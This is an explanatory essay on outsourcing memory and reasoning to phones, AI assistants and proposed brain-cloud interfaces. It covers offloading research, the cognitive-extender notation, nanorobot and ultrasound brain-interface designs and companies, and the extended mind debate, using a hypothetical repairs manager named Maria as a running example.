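# Brain extenders and cloud-connected thinking: the economics and safety of outsourcing memory and reasoning to devices

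## What it means to outsource memory and reasoning

People have long used tools such as diaries, maps and slide rules to help them remember and reason. Phones and AI assistants now take over much more of this work, and some researchers and companies want to connect the brain itself to AI running in remote data centres. In a 2013 interview with Fortune, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil called smartphones "very literally brain extenders" and predicted that devices the size of blood cells would link brains to the cloud in the 2030s. His term is loose and covers anything from a phone to an implant. Researchers have a more careful term, "cognitive extender", which has a definition and some notation.

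Maria, a hypothetical repairs manager for a block of flats, uses an AI assistant on her phone throughout her working day. One day it reminds her of a boiler inspection at ten, gives her a route around roadworks, drafts a reply to an angry tenant, and compares three quotes for a new roof and recommends one.

The appointment is stored in a database on the provider's servers, with a copy on the phone. A mapping service computes the route from traffic data that Maria never sees. A language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of it, runs in a data centre, where it writes the reply and reads and ranks the quotes. Maria knows that there is an inspection, that her phone will remind her of it, what she wants the tenant to understand, and how much the building can spend. She has her own opinion about the roof only if she read the quotes.

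*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) uses the term "execution locus" for who carries out each mental step, such as retrieving, comparing, calculating or revising. This is more informative than how often someone uses AI. Two people may each use an assistant ten times in a day, but if one uses it to polish her sentences and the other to get the core of his argument, they have done very different amounts of thinking.

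### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists call what Maria does cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task demands less of the mind. The paper's opening examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated image, which shows how broad the definition is, and setting a reminder on a phone. The debate about AI mostly concerns the narrower case of using something outside the head, such as a note, a phone or an AI, to reduce the mental work a task needs.

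Outsourcing memory is often sensible. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models people as weighing the value of remembering something against the effort of setting a reminder and the space the item would take up in short-term memory. That space is limited, while the store of reminders is practically unlimited. Suppose Maria would remember 55 of 100 small errands unaided and all 100 with alerts. She would have to type in 100 alerts to save 45 errands, which is worth the effort if a forgotten errand means a flooded flat but not if it means a late birthday card. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), reminders can cut memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more, though the effort of setting them would become unacceptable if people did it for every routine activity.

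Risko says in the University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* (2016) that offloading frees mental resources and should bring a net benefit if the person uses them for something productive.

Reminders are the easy case because they only store information. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI takes over the composition as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) draws the line slightly differently. It distinguishes offloading, which means handing over a narrow task such as arithmetic while keeping control of the overall method, from what the researchers Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. Maria offloads in this strict sense when she lets the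 assistant add up the figures in the roof quotes, but she surrenders if she forwards its recommendation to the owners unread. Under the broader definition, both are offloading, and surrender is the extreme form.

### Cognitive extenders and their notation

A cognitive extender is the thing a person uses for offloading, once the two have become closely tied. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines it as an external element, physical or virtual, whose coupling to a person enables or improves her thinking, such that "all – or more than – its positive effect" disappears when the element does. The paper deliberately avoids the word "offloading" because cases like the tilted head may not involve an extender.

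Each part of this definition excludes something. "External" excludes drugs that sharpen attention, since they work inside the head, and rules of thumb that a person has learned. Natural objects can qualify, as the sun does for someone who steers by it. The coupling requirement excludes tasks that are handed off entirely, such as sending a whole novel for machine translation and getting back a finished text.

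The definition's odd clause about loss is clearer with numbers. Suppose Maria scores 60 out of 100 on a task before she has the assistant and 80 with it. If she loses the assistant after a year and scores 60 again, she has lost all of the benefit. If she scores 50, she has lost more than the benefit, because her own skill has atrophied. If she scores 70, she has learned something from the tool, so under a strict reading of the definition it was not purely an extender.

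Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A for the person and E for the system, and use translation as their running example. They give the example for the outsourced, learned and extended cases. The rows below for A + E and A[∅] apply their definitions to the same translator.

| Notation | Arrangement | A translator and her program |
|---|---|---|
| A + E | Person and system cooperate as separate workers | She and the program each translate half of a manual, and she joins the halves |
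| A[E] | The system extends the person | She works through the text with the program, sentence by sentence, and corrects it where it fails |
| A ← E | The system replaces the person | The publisher runs the manual through the program and prints the result |
| A with E internalised | The person has learned what the system does | She has studied the program's better solutions and now finds such phrases without it |
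| A[∅] | The extender is gone | The service shuts down and she faces the next page alone |

They are most interested in row A[E]. Someone who occasionally uses a translation program on a whole text gets little more than the program's own quality. Someone who uses it regularly and interactively learns which passages to hand over, sees where the program fails and throws out sentences that make no sense. Even with only a little knowledge of the two languages, she can then do much better than either she or the program would alone. This argument was about 2019 software and assumes the user can recognise a bad sentence, which is less certain when the system translates far better than she does.

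The same program could appear in every row, but the coupling changes, and so does what is worth measuring. An exam measures A[∅] if phones are banned and A[E] if they are allowed, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold leave open which one a college or an employer should want. On safety, they more firmly identify the person at risk as A[∅], who has got used to the extender and then has to do without it. Her unaided ability may differ from what it was before she had the tool, as Maria's 50 differs from her 60.

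An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI to do some of the thinking itself. A notebook holds what its owner wrote in it, but an AI extender can also build a model of its user and adjust to her. In one of the paper's examples, a system detects a word its user tends to say just before she makes a compelling argument, then suggests that word to her to prompt more such arguments. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which is about AI and delusions, uses the concept to describe how personalised systems become part of someone's mental routines. Whether the machine itself thinks is a separate dispute, and the notation works either way. Dror and Harnad's *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology* (2008) argues that people extend their abilities by offloading onto technology without the technology becoming a thinker.

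AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are harder to count as extensions of the mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider a tool's lack of autonomy crucial to calling it an extension. *Towards a Science Exocortex* (Yager, 2024) nevertheless describes a swarm of agents as an extension of the researcher's mind. The agents would run instruments, explore data, search the literature and exchange messages with one another, bringing only the most important decisions to the human. By Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 test, much of this looks more like A ← E.

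### Three kinds of connection, and the cloud

Extenders also differ in how they exchange information with the user. The familiar kind is the assistant on a phone or computer, which takes in typed or spoken words and returns text, pictures or speech, so everything has to pass through the user's fingers, voice, eyes and ears. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart wrote in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that a person's entire effect on the world depends on what she can send out through limited motor channels, based on what she takes in through limited sensory ones.

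Wearables use the same senses but act without being asked. A watch buzzes when it is time to leave, and a body-worn camera or microphone keeps a record without anyone deciding to write things down. Hernández-Orallo and Vold imagined a listening aid that follows several conversations at once and alerts the wearer when one turns to something interesting. A borderline case is AlterEgo, an MIT Media Lab device that picks up signals from peripheral nerves so that the wearer can ask a computer a question without speaking aloud.

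A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Some are already in medical use. In Qualcomm's *The Man-Machine Merger* (2012), Kurzweil pointed to implants that relieve rigidity in people with Parkinson's disease. These implants are a weak precedent for outsourced thinking because they don't remember or reason for the patient. They change how the brain itself works, which puts them outside the definition of an extender. A brain/cloud interface, the proposed two-way link between a living brain and computers in remote data centres, would count as an extender because much of the processing would happen outside the skull.

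The cloud, here, means computers that a company runs in data centres and that customers reach over a network. Its main attraction is that many users can share the cost of computing power that few of them could afford alone. This idea is older than the internet. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) judged the computers of his day too fast and too costly to serve one person's thinking, and he pictured a network of "thinking centers" wired to individual users, with the expense divided among them. The cloud also stores data remotely, so someone who loses a phone can have every appointment back on a new one the same day.

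In exchange, she depends on a network and a company. A paper diary works without a mobile signal, and its manufacturer cannot alter it, raise its price or withdraw it after the sale. A cloud assistant's provider can do all three, so A[E] may turn into A[∅] overnight for reasons unrelated to Maria. Hernández-Orallo and Vold wanted certification to cover extenders while they operate and, most of all, when they change or stop working.

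### Where the idea came from

Licklider belongs to a tradition called intelligence amplification, which uses computers to strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm and let the owner link any two items in a lasting trail, much as the mind moves by association. Licklider tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding things, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted machines to do that part while people set the goals and judged the results, but he expected this partnership to be temporary because machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. Engelbart imagined an architect whose computer "clerk" calculates that one window will throw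 glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and he counted language, methods and training as means of augmentation alongside the machine. In the late 1990s Ben Houston, then a student of cognitive science, coined "exocortex" for an organ outside the brain that aids high-level thinking by guiding attention and correcting faulty reasoning as a person thinks. *Origins of the Term Exocortex* (Houston, 2025) dates the word to late 1999, but in a comment under the blog post *Found Words* (2005) Houston had dated it to autumn 1998 and said that others had coined it too. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) spread the word as a name for a cloud of software agents around a person's mind, and Yager's swarm is closer to Stross's meaning than to Houston's.

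### Three positions

People disagree about what to make of a day like Maria's. Most of the disagreement is between three positions, which can be partly combined. Kurzweil and other advocates of a direct link hold that the brain's own capacity limits thinking, and that engineers should raise that limit by connecting brains to AI in the cloud. Philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, hold that a device she relies on constantly can already be part of her mind. Critics of dependence hold that someone who keeps receiving finished answers, instead of searching, comparing and working things out, becomes passive and loses control of her own thinking. *Outsourcing cognition* (2025) is a recent example of this criticism.

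## The case for linking the brain directly to cloud AI

Advocates of a direct link first argue that phones are too slow. At an event in Palo Alto in September 2026, Kurzweil called smartphones and other external devices a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI, and said he ultimately wants to merge the phone with the brain (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Maria's roof quotes illustrate the delay. She has to realise she has a question, take out the phone, type, wait, read the answer and fit it to what she already knows. With the link Kurzweil wants, her question would reach a data centre as it formed in her head, and the answer would return the same way.

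### Why advocates want it

Kurzweil's deeper concern is capacity, because the skull limits the size of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of language, planning and abstract thought. In a 2014 TED talk, he argued that growth in the front part of the neocortex made language, art and science possible for our ancestors, and that a further expansion could bring a comparable leap. He expected tiny robots to "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud", which could keep growing because no skull encloses it. According to R&D World, he expects humans and machines to merge by 2045 and intelligence to "expand a millionfold". No scale exists for measuring such a gain, but his dates are easier to check, starting with his 2013 forecast that devices would link brains to the cloud in the 2030s.

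Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that the link between people and their machines is too slow, especially when people send information. Someone can take in a whole screen at a glance but has to reply by typing with two thumbs. Musk could be right even if Kurzweil is wrong that the skull limits the brain's capacity, and vice versa. Researchers who have measured how fast people think doubt that typing speed is the main limit.

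Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on neither premise. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that the merge between humans and machines had already begun. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think, and that people then improve the systems that are shaping them. He said a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, and by that definition Maria has already merged. In a footnote, he said that he had lost his attention span and was angry and unhappy more often. A critic of dependence could cite the same observations, but Altman supported merging, partly because he thought nobody could stop it.

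Altman's main reason for welcoming a merge is protective. Suppose someone will build AI more capable than people, whatever anyone else decides. If people and AI remain separate and both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, and the less capable party has good reason to fear the outcome. A merge would prevent this by making them "one team" whose members care about everyone's well-being. Otherwise, Altman guessed, humanity would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control, and would fade away. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) made a related case in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, that a brain link could offset the dangers of human-level AI by raising human abilities alongside it. The argument compares the link with being left behind, so it doesn't require the link to be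 safe in itself, and someone who expects superhuman AI soon could accept it while disliking the idea of wires in the head. But it holds only if the person who joins the AI still has a real say afterwards, which advocates have to show separately.

OpenAI gave milder reasons for investing in the field. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as the next in a series of more direct ways for people to tell a computer what they want, and as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI". It does not mention a rival species. OpenAI was investing in a company that its own chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded in a personal capacity. Alex Blania, another co-founder, made a larger claim in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. He considers such a device "equally important as AGI itself" (AGI is AI with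 general abilities at the human level) because it would let people use very capable systems to become more creative and understand more.

### A robot at every synapse

Martins and colleagues also published the most detailed technical design for the link. Their team of twelve includes Robert Freitas, who has written about medical nanorobots since the 1990s, and one person from Kurzweil Technologies, so the paper develops Kurzweil's idea rather than independently checking it.

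They see the matter as urgent because knowledge grows faster than anyone can learn it. They write that it doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 13 months by 2006, and may come to double every 12 hours. The last figure cannot describe knowledge, because doubling every 12 hours for a year would multiply the total by more than 10²¹⁹, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. They took the figures from an IBM white paper on how businesses dump data, and stored data can grow quickly without containing much that anyone needs to learn. It is still true that nobody can read everything even in a small field, but that was true long before 2006, and people coped by specialising.

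The design would record all of the brain's electrical signalling. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down their output fibres. The signals cross to other neurons at about 242 trillion junctions called synapses. Some 85 billion glial cells support the neurons. Martins and colleagues assign one kind of robot to neurons, another to synapses and a third to glial cells.

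| Robot | Where it would sit | Number | Volume of each | Total volume | Share of a 1,350 cm³ brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | Inside each neuron, where the output fibre begins and most spikes start | 86 billion | 10 µm³ | 0.86 cm³ | 0.06% |
| Gliabot | Inside each glial cell | 85 billion | 10 µm³ | 0.85 cm³ | 0.06% |
| Synaptobot | Inside neurons, close to the synapses | 24 to 242 trillion | 0.5 µm³ | 12 to 121 cm³ | 0.9% to 9% |

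Medical staff would inject the robots into the bloodstream, which would carry them to the brain's smallest vessels. Every neuron lies within two or three cells of one of these vessels. The robots would then have to cross the blood–brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Martins and colleagues suggest that the robots could look for natural gaps of about half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), or that doctors could temporarily loosen the barrier with ultrasound or the drug mannitol. The robots might also squeeze between the cells of the vessel wall, as white blood cells do. White blood cells are several times wider than an endoneurobot, which would be about 2.2 micrometres across, but they are soft and the wall cells help them through. The robot would be hard, and the wall cells might not help it.

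About a trillion carrier robots would deliver the synaptobots to the neurons. Each would carry 24 at a time and make ten round trips, for a total of 240 trillion synaptobots, or about one per synapse. The synaptobots would then crawl from the body of the neuron along its fibres at no more than about a micrometre a second, roughly as fast as the cell's own moving parts. Because synapses form and disappear throughout life, the endoneurobots would keep reporting where the brain needed new synaptobots.

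Once in place, each synaptobot would use tiny transistors on its surface to detect the timing and strength of every spike. It would pass the data to the endoneurobot in the same neuron, sometimes with help from nearby gliabots. The endoneurobot would send the data through a network of very thin optical fibres that other robots would already have laid inside the body. The fibres would lead to central units that transmit to a supercomputer outside the body, which would communicate with the cloud.

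The claimed data rate is the product of 242 trillion synapses, about 18 spikes per synapse per second and about 13 bits to describe each spike. That comes to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which the paper's summary rounds to 6 × 10¹⁶. The total depends heavily on what is counted, and Martins and colleagues report that published estimates of the brain's electrical data rate run from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits per second. Their own figure would exceed the capacity of any existing connection. One person's brain would fill about 345 cables like the transatlantic one they mention, which carries 160 trillion bits per second. They accept that the connection to the cloud would be the bottleneck and propose sending only the data relevant to a given use. The figure therefore describes how much data the robots would record, not how fast Maria could ask a question or take in an answer.

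The volume of the robots is a problem too. At half a cubic micrometre each, 242 trillion synaptobots would fill 121 cubic centimetres, or 9 per cent of the brain. The lower figure of 0.9 per cent is for robots that each carry ten sensors and cover ten synapses. Martins and colleagues compare these figures with a safety limit of 1 to 10 per cent, which Freitas proposed in 2003, and conclude that the robots just fit. The fit looks tighter than that, because their delivery plan uses one robot for every synapse, which puts the design at 9 per cent, and the fibre network takes up another 30 cubic centimetres. If all of that lay inside the brain, it would fill about 11 per cent. The trillion carriers would add 20 cubic centimetres more while they worked. The limit is itself a calculation that nobody has been able to test, because no such robots exist.

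Nobody has built the fibre network, the carriers or the transmitters either. The paper's pictures are artists' impressions, captioned as not showing actual designs. The robots would be made of diamond-like material, and making them in such numbers would take a "nanofactory", which nobody has built. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology theorist, lead a collaboration that hopes to build the first one.

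Existing work covers separate pieces of the plan. Researchers have injected a fine electronic mesh into brain tissue through a needle and recorded from single neurons for eight months or more. Others have used magnetic nanoparticles to influence electrical activity deep in the brains of mice, though at least 90 per cent of nanoparticles injected into a vein lodge elsewhere in the body before they reach the brain. The paper's closest example of a brain/cloud link is an experiment with a game like Tetris. Two players who could see the screen decided whether to rotate a block, and scalp electrodes picked up each player's yes or no. The answers went through the cloud to a third player, who could not see the screen and received them as magnetic pulses to the back of the head. Five groups averaged 81 per cent accuracy.

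Martins and colleagues judge that current techniques, even if improved, cannot scale up to a full interface. They still call it "conceivable" that nanorobots will provide one within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. "Conceivable" is a weak word for a forecast, and the date depends on a factory that has to be built first.

They also doubt part of the benefit. They imagine nearly instantaneous learning, but concede that injecting facts into a brain may not produce understanding, or the kind of reflection that leads to imagination and creativity. They are more hopeful about manual skills such as playing the piano or brain surgery, which they regard as imprinted in particular brain regions. As a first proof of "instant learning" they cite an experiment in which volunteers learned to match activity in their visual cortex to a target pattern and then did better on a visual task. But the volunteers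 practised with feedback over several days, so the experiment shows an unusual way of training and is a poor precedent for uploading. Even if a link put all three roof quotes into Maria's memory, she might still not notice that one roofer had left out the scaffolding.

### What companies are building now

No funded company is trying to reach every synapse. The companies differ mainly in what they put into the head.

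Neuralink's implant picks up signals from neurons through electrodes and sends them to a computer. In January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying the electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, and the implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The AI stays outside his skull, so Ashlee Vance's LIFE cover story, *The Merge*, overstates the case when it describes AI "fused right into his brain".

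Other firms implant electrodes with less damage to the brain. Synchron mounts them on a stent, a tiny hollow cylinder of the kind that holds arteries open. A surgeon can slide the stent up through the jugular vein to a vessel beside the motor cortex without opening the skull. Physics World's *Plug me in* reports that paralysed people in Synchron's trials have operated computers with the device.

All electrodes detect only the neurons close to them. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), the company Aleph estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph is developing a rival method and has a reason to stress this limit, but its reasoning is sound. A small patch of motor cortex is enough to steer a cursor, but an interface that carried whole thoughts would need to cover much more of the brain. Pushing electrodes deeper also risks damage and scarring,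 which weakens the signal over time.

Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound. The company launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* names OpenAI as the biggest contributor, although OpenAI has not disclosed the amount. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, while today's deepest implants of this kind reach a few millimetres. But ultrasound alone mostly shows blood flow, an indirect and delayed sign of neurons' activity. Merge therefore wants to add proteins to neurons that respond to the cell's activity in a way ultrasound can detect. The company hasn't said how it would deliver them, but the likely route is gene therapy, which gives cells the genetic instructions to make the proteins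 themselves. The device might at first rest on the membrane that covers the brain, and later move outside the head.

Sumner Norman, a scientist who co-founded Merge, puts the resolution of ultrasound at about a hundred micrometres. A cube of neocortex that wide contains about 44 neurons and 280,000 synapses, based on cell counts from Martins and colleagues. A working Merge device would cover far more of the brain than Neuralink's threads do, but at this resolution each reading would mix the activity of dozens of cells. OpenAI expects AI to compensate by interpreting a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals". Noisier signals require more guesswork from the software, which makes it harder for users to tell their own intentions from the system's interpretation of them.

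Most of Merge's technology is not yet ready for clinical use. Core Memory reported that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Neurotech Reports, a trade publication, adds that engineered proteins may turn up in cells that researchers did not mean to target. Blania himself expects the work to take many years. The hardware has advanced faster. In September 2026 Merge signed a multi-year licence for ultrasound chips with Butterfly Network (2026), which can still supply other companies. A month later another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and said it would also license Butterfly's chips, according to *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026). Aleph has produced a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in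 a living human brain through the intact skull, but reading thoughts would require much more.

Subsense, the company that hosted Kurzweil in Palo Alto, wants to deliver a brain interface through the nose. Users would inhale nanoparticles, much like an allergy spray, and magnetic fields would guide the particles to the right part of the brain. The company's chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, calls this approach "invasive but non-surgical" in MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Nanoparticles & Neurotech*. Neurotech Reports describes two types of particle. The first has a core that changes shape in a magnetic field and a shell that turns the strain into a voltage, so magnetic coils in a cap could stimulate nearby neurons. The second scatters light differently depending on the electric field around it, so a light sensor in the cap could read the neurons' activity. Unlike the robots in the 2019 design,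 these particles have no motor or computer and only respond to what the cap does.

The stimulating particles have better evidence behind them. A contributed article in MedCity News (2025) describes tests in mice in which they matched implanted electrodes at stimulating deep parts of the brain. Results have been inconsistent, however. Nanowerk (2026) reports that one batch could make neurons fire while a nearly identical batch barely affected them, and that no theory explained why. *Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* (Zhang, Shotbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines the physics behind this. Particles also raise their own safety questions, such as where else in the body they travel, how long they stay and what repeated doses do.

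Kurzweil became Subsense's product and vision adviser in September 2026, so he now has a role in selling the idea he praises. The company has raised $27 million, about a tenth of what Merge has raised, and is still experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the event was a non-working mock-up. The Rundown AI's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense's push for a brain interface* gives the company's targets as pilot studies in people between 2027 and 2029, a medical product between 2029 and 2031, and a consumer version from 2031. Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, reports that the company is targeting Parkinson's disease first, and the link to AI that Kurzweil wants is a longer-term goal.

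## The case that our devices are already part of our minds

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some thinking already happens outside the head, in the objects people use while they think, and that some beliefs are located there too. The companies trying to get signals through the skull assume instead that the mind stops there. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Maria can merge with a computer without an implant, by using her phone in a certain way. Much of the argument is about which ways of using it would count.

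### Tetris, Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which the player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. She can rotate a shape in her imagination to see whether it fits, or press a button that rotates it on the screen. They add a science-fiction option, a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Imagined rotation is plainly thinking, and the implant seems to be on a par with it. Pressing the button runs the same computation as the implant, but outside the skull. Excluding the button for that reason assumes that thinking can't happen outside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

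Real Tetris players do use the rotate button to think. In 1994, the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including 200 to select the button, compared with about 1,000 in the head. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit.

Clark and Chalmers conclude from this that when part of the world does a job we would not hesitate to call thinking if it went on in someone's head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. This rule later became known as the parity principle.

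Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as cognitive processes, can extend beyond the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because most of a person's beliefs sit unused in memory most of the time. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the address in his notebook was available to guide him just as Inga's memory was available to guide her. They then imagine a Twin Otto with an identical brain whose notebook mistakenly lists 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street,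 so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their bodies differs.

The most common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is once he has read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto, after years of using his notebook, reaches for it with as little thought as Inga gives to using her memory.

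The thesis doesn't make the notebook conscious. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone. Nor does it cover every notebook. They pick out four features of Otto's:

- He rarely acts on a matter without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

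They were least sure of the last condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark leaves it out of his later list. A book in his home library fails the conditions on that shorter list, and the implant meets them. Google on a phone fails because people don't, or at least shouldn't, automatically trust what it returns.

### Maria's assistant on the four conditions

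Maria has her phone with her all day, so her assistant does well on constancy. Flat batteries and network failures don't change that, because Inga's beliefs survive sleep and drink, and Otto's survive his showers, when he has to leave the notebook outside. Unlike Otto's showers, though, an outage at a data centre can take the same resource from everyone who relies on it at once. Clark told New Scientist that people who extend themselves into online services make themselves vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks, although he doesn't regard the extension itself as good or bad. Habit also matters. Clark and Chalmers say that a diary counts for less if its owner often answers "I don't know" without opening it. Maria never schedules an inspection without the assistant but rarely asks it about the tenants' families, so it might hold some of her beliefs and not others.

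Maria can look up an appointment at a glance. A question about roofs takes longer, because she has to phrase it, read several paragraphs and perhaps ask again. Slowness alone wouldn't worry Clark and Chalmers, but they hesitate over someone who has to struggle for information and gets mixed results. An assistant whose answer changes with the wording of the question comes closer to that case.

Trust is a harder test. Maria relies on her calendar without verifying it, as Otto does with his notebook, but she ought to verify the recommendation about the roof. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* draws the awkward conclusion that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending her mind with it. A careless user who accepts whatever the model writes would pass the trust test.

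One response is to accept this, since the conditions describe what belongs to a person's mind, and much of what belongs there is false or badly founded. Twin Otto, for example, does believe that the museum is on 51st Street, though he is wrong. *Hallucinating with AI* extends the point to delusions, arguing that they can be spread across a user and a chatbot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers to drop the demand for automatic trust and talk about AI extenders, whose definition doesn't include it. That covers the careful user but gives up the claim that the machine is part of her mind. The careful user is also more like Inga than the argument assumes, since people sometimes doubt their memories and Clark asks only for "more-or-less" automatic acceptance.

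The assistant does worst on past endorsement. Otto wrote his notebook entries himself, and Maria entered the inspection in her calendar, or at least agreed to it when the assistant found the date in an email. But the roof recommendation didn't exist until she asked for it, so she couldn't have believed it beforehand. Her case is more like the Tetris example than Otto's. Comparing the quotes may be reasoning that runs partly outside her head, even though the result was never one of her stored beliefs.

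In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) propose the term "midtended" for creation that falls between what a person intends and directs from within and what an outside process contributes. Maria's reply to the angry tenant is an example. She knows what she wants him to understand, the model supplies the sentences, and one of them may contain an argument that she hadn't thought of and now adopts as her own.

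Past endorsement also protects Otto, because it ties the notebook's contents to his own judgement. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto believes what someone else has secretly written in it, and declined to give a general answer. With a cloud assistant, other people routinely change what the user is told. After an update, the assistant may answer Maria's question about the same three quotes differently, and she can't inspect what changed. She can't inspect her own memory either, but it doesn't belong to a company with its own reasons for preferring one answer to another.

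The assistant also serves millions of other people, but that needn't disqualify it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and he serves other customers too. What he holds for her, though, is specific to her. The closest match in Maria's case is the assistant's stored record of her appointments, building and preferences. The language model that everyone shares is a much weaker candidate.

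Some philosophers find the four conditions too easy to meet, and would also require that the tool fit its owner and that she adapt her habits to it. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) requires that the system and its user adapt to each other, that they affect each other causally, and that the system do the job of the mental function it takes over. A critic who still denies that such a system is part of the user's cognition must either reject functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of what it does and not what it is made of, or name something testable that is missing. Ownership looks like a candidate. As Clark and Chalmers point out, a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't mean she lacks beliefs. But nobody routinely rewrites Inga's memory, as a company might rewrite what is stored in a system it owns.

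### Who reaches for the notebook

Clark has since tested the thesis on a language model. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions as Clark would. They split 58 of his publications, almost a million words, into passages. A program then converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, an app converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and gives them to the model with the question. The model thus works from an outside store, as Otto does, and the three philosophers asked whether its thinking extends into that store as Otto's does.

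They concluded that it doesn't. One doubt was about who starts the search. Otto reaches for his notebook, but in Digital Andy the app fetches the passages and the model receives them. Maria asks for the comparison of roofs, while the boiler reminder arrives unprompted. If initiative counts, the reminder is less a part of her mind than the comparison. That test seems too strict, because ordinary memories also come to mind without anyone looking for them.

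The other doubt was that the model already knew some of Clark's philosophy without the store. Smart and colleagues compare this to a version of Inga who carries a notebook although she remembers the address. They think this redundancy alone does little to rule out extension, because someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in her head may still do it on paper, and the paper plays the same role either way. So under the extended mind thesis, Maria's phone could be part of her mind even if she could manage without it. Whether it counts as a cognitive extender, however, depends on what she loses when the phone is gone.

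### Coupling and belonging

Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of the thesis, open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Showing that a person is closely connected to an object doesn't show that the object is part of her. Nerves are coupled to the muscles they contract, for example, but they aren't part of those muscles. If close connection were enough, a rock that someone always carried, often consulted and trusted implicitly would count as her memory.

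Adams and Aizawa (2001) argue in *The bounds of cognition* that whether a process counts as thinking depends on the nature of the process, and they propose two marks of thinking. The first is that it involves content that doesn't derive its meaning from somewhere else. The word "dog" on paper means dog because English speakers treat it that way, whereas a thought about a dog needs no such agreement. The writing in Otto's notebook has only the kind of meaning that depends on agreement. The second mark is that thinking follows its own regularities. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but notebooks show no such pattern. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled account of what makes a process cognitive. They also accept that thinking could extend beyond the body, and deny only that anyone has shown that it does.

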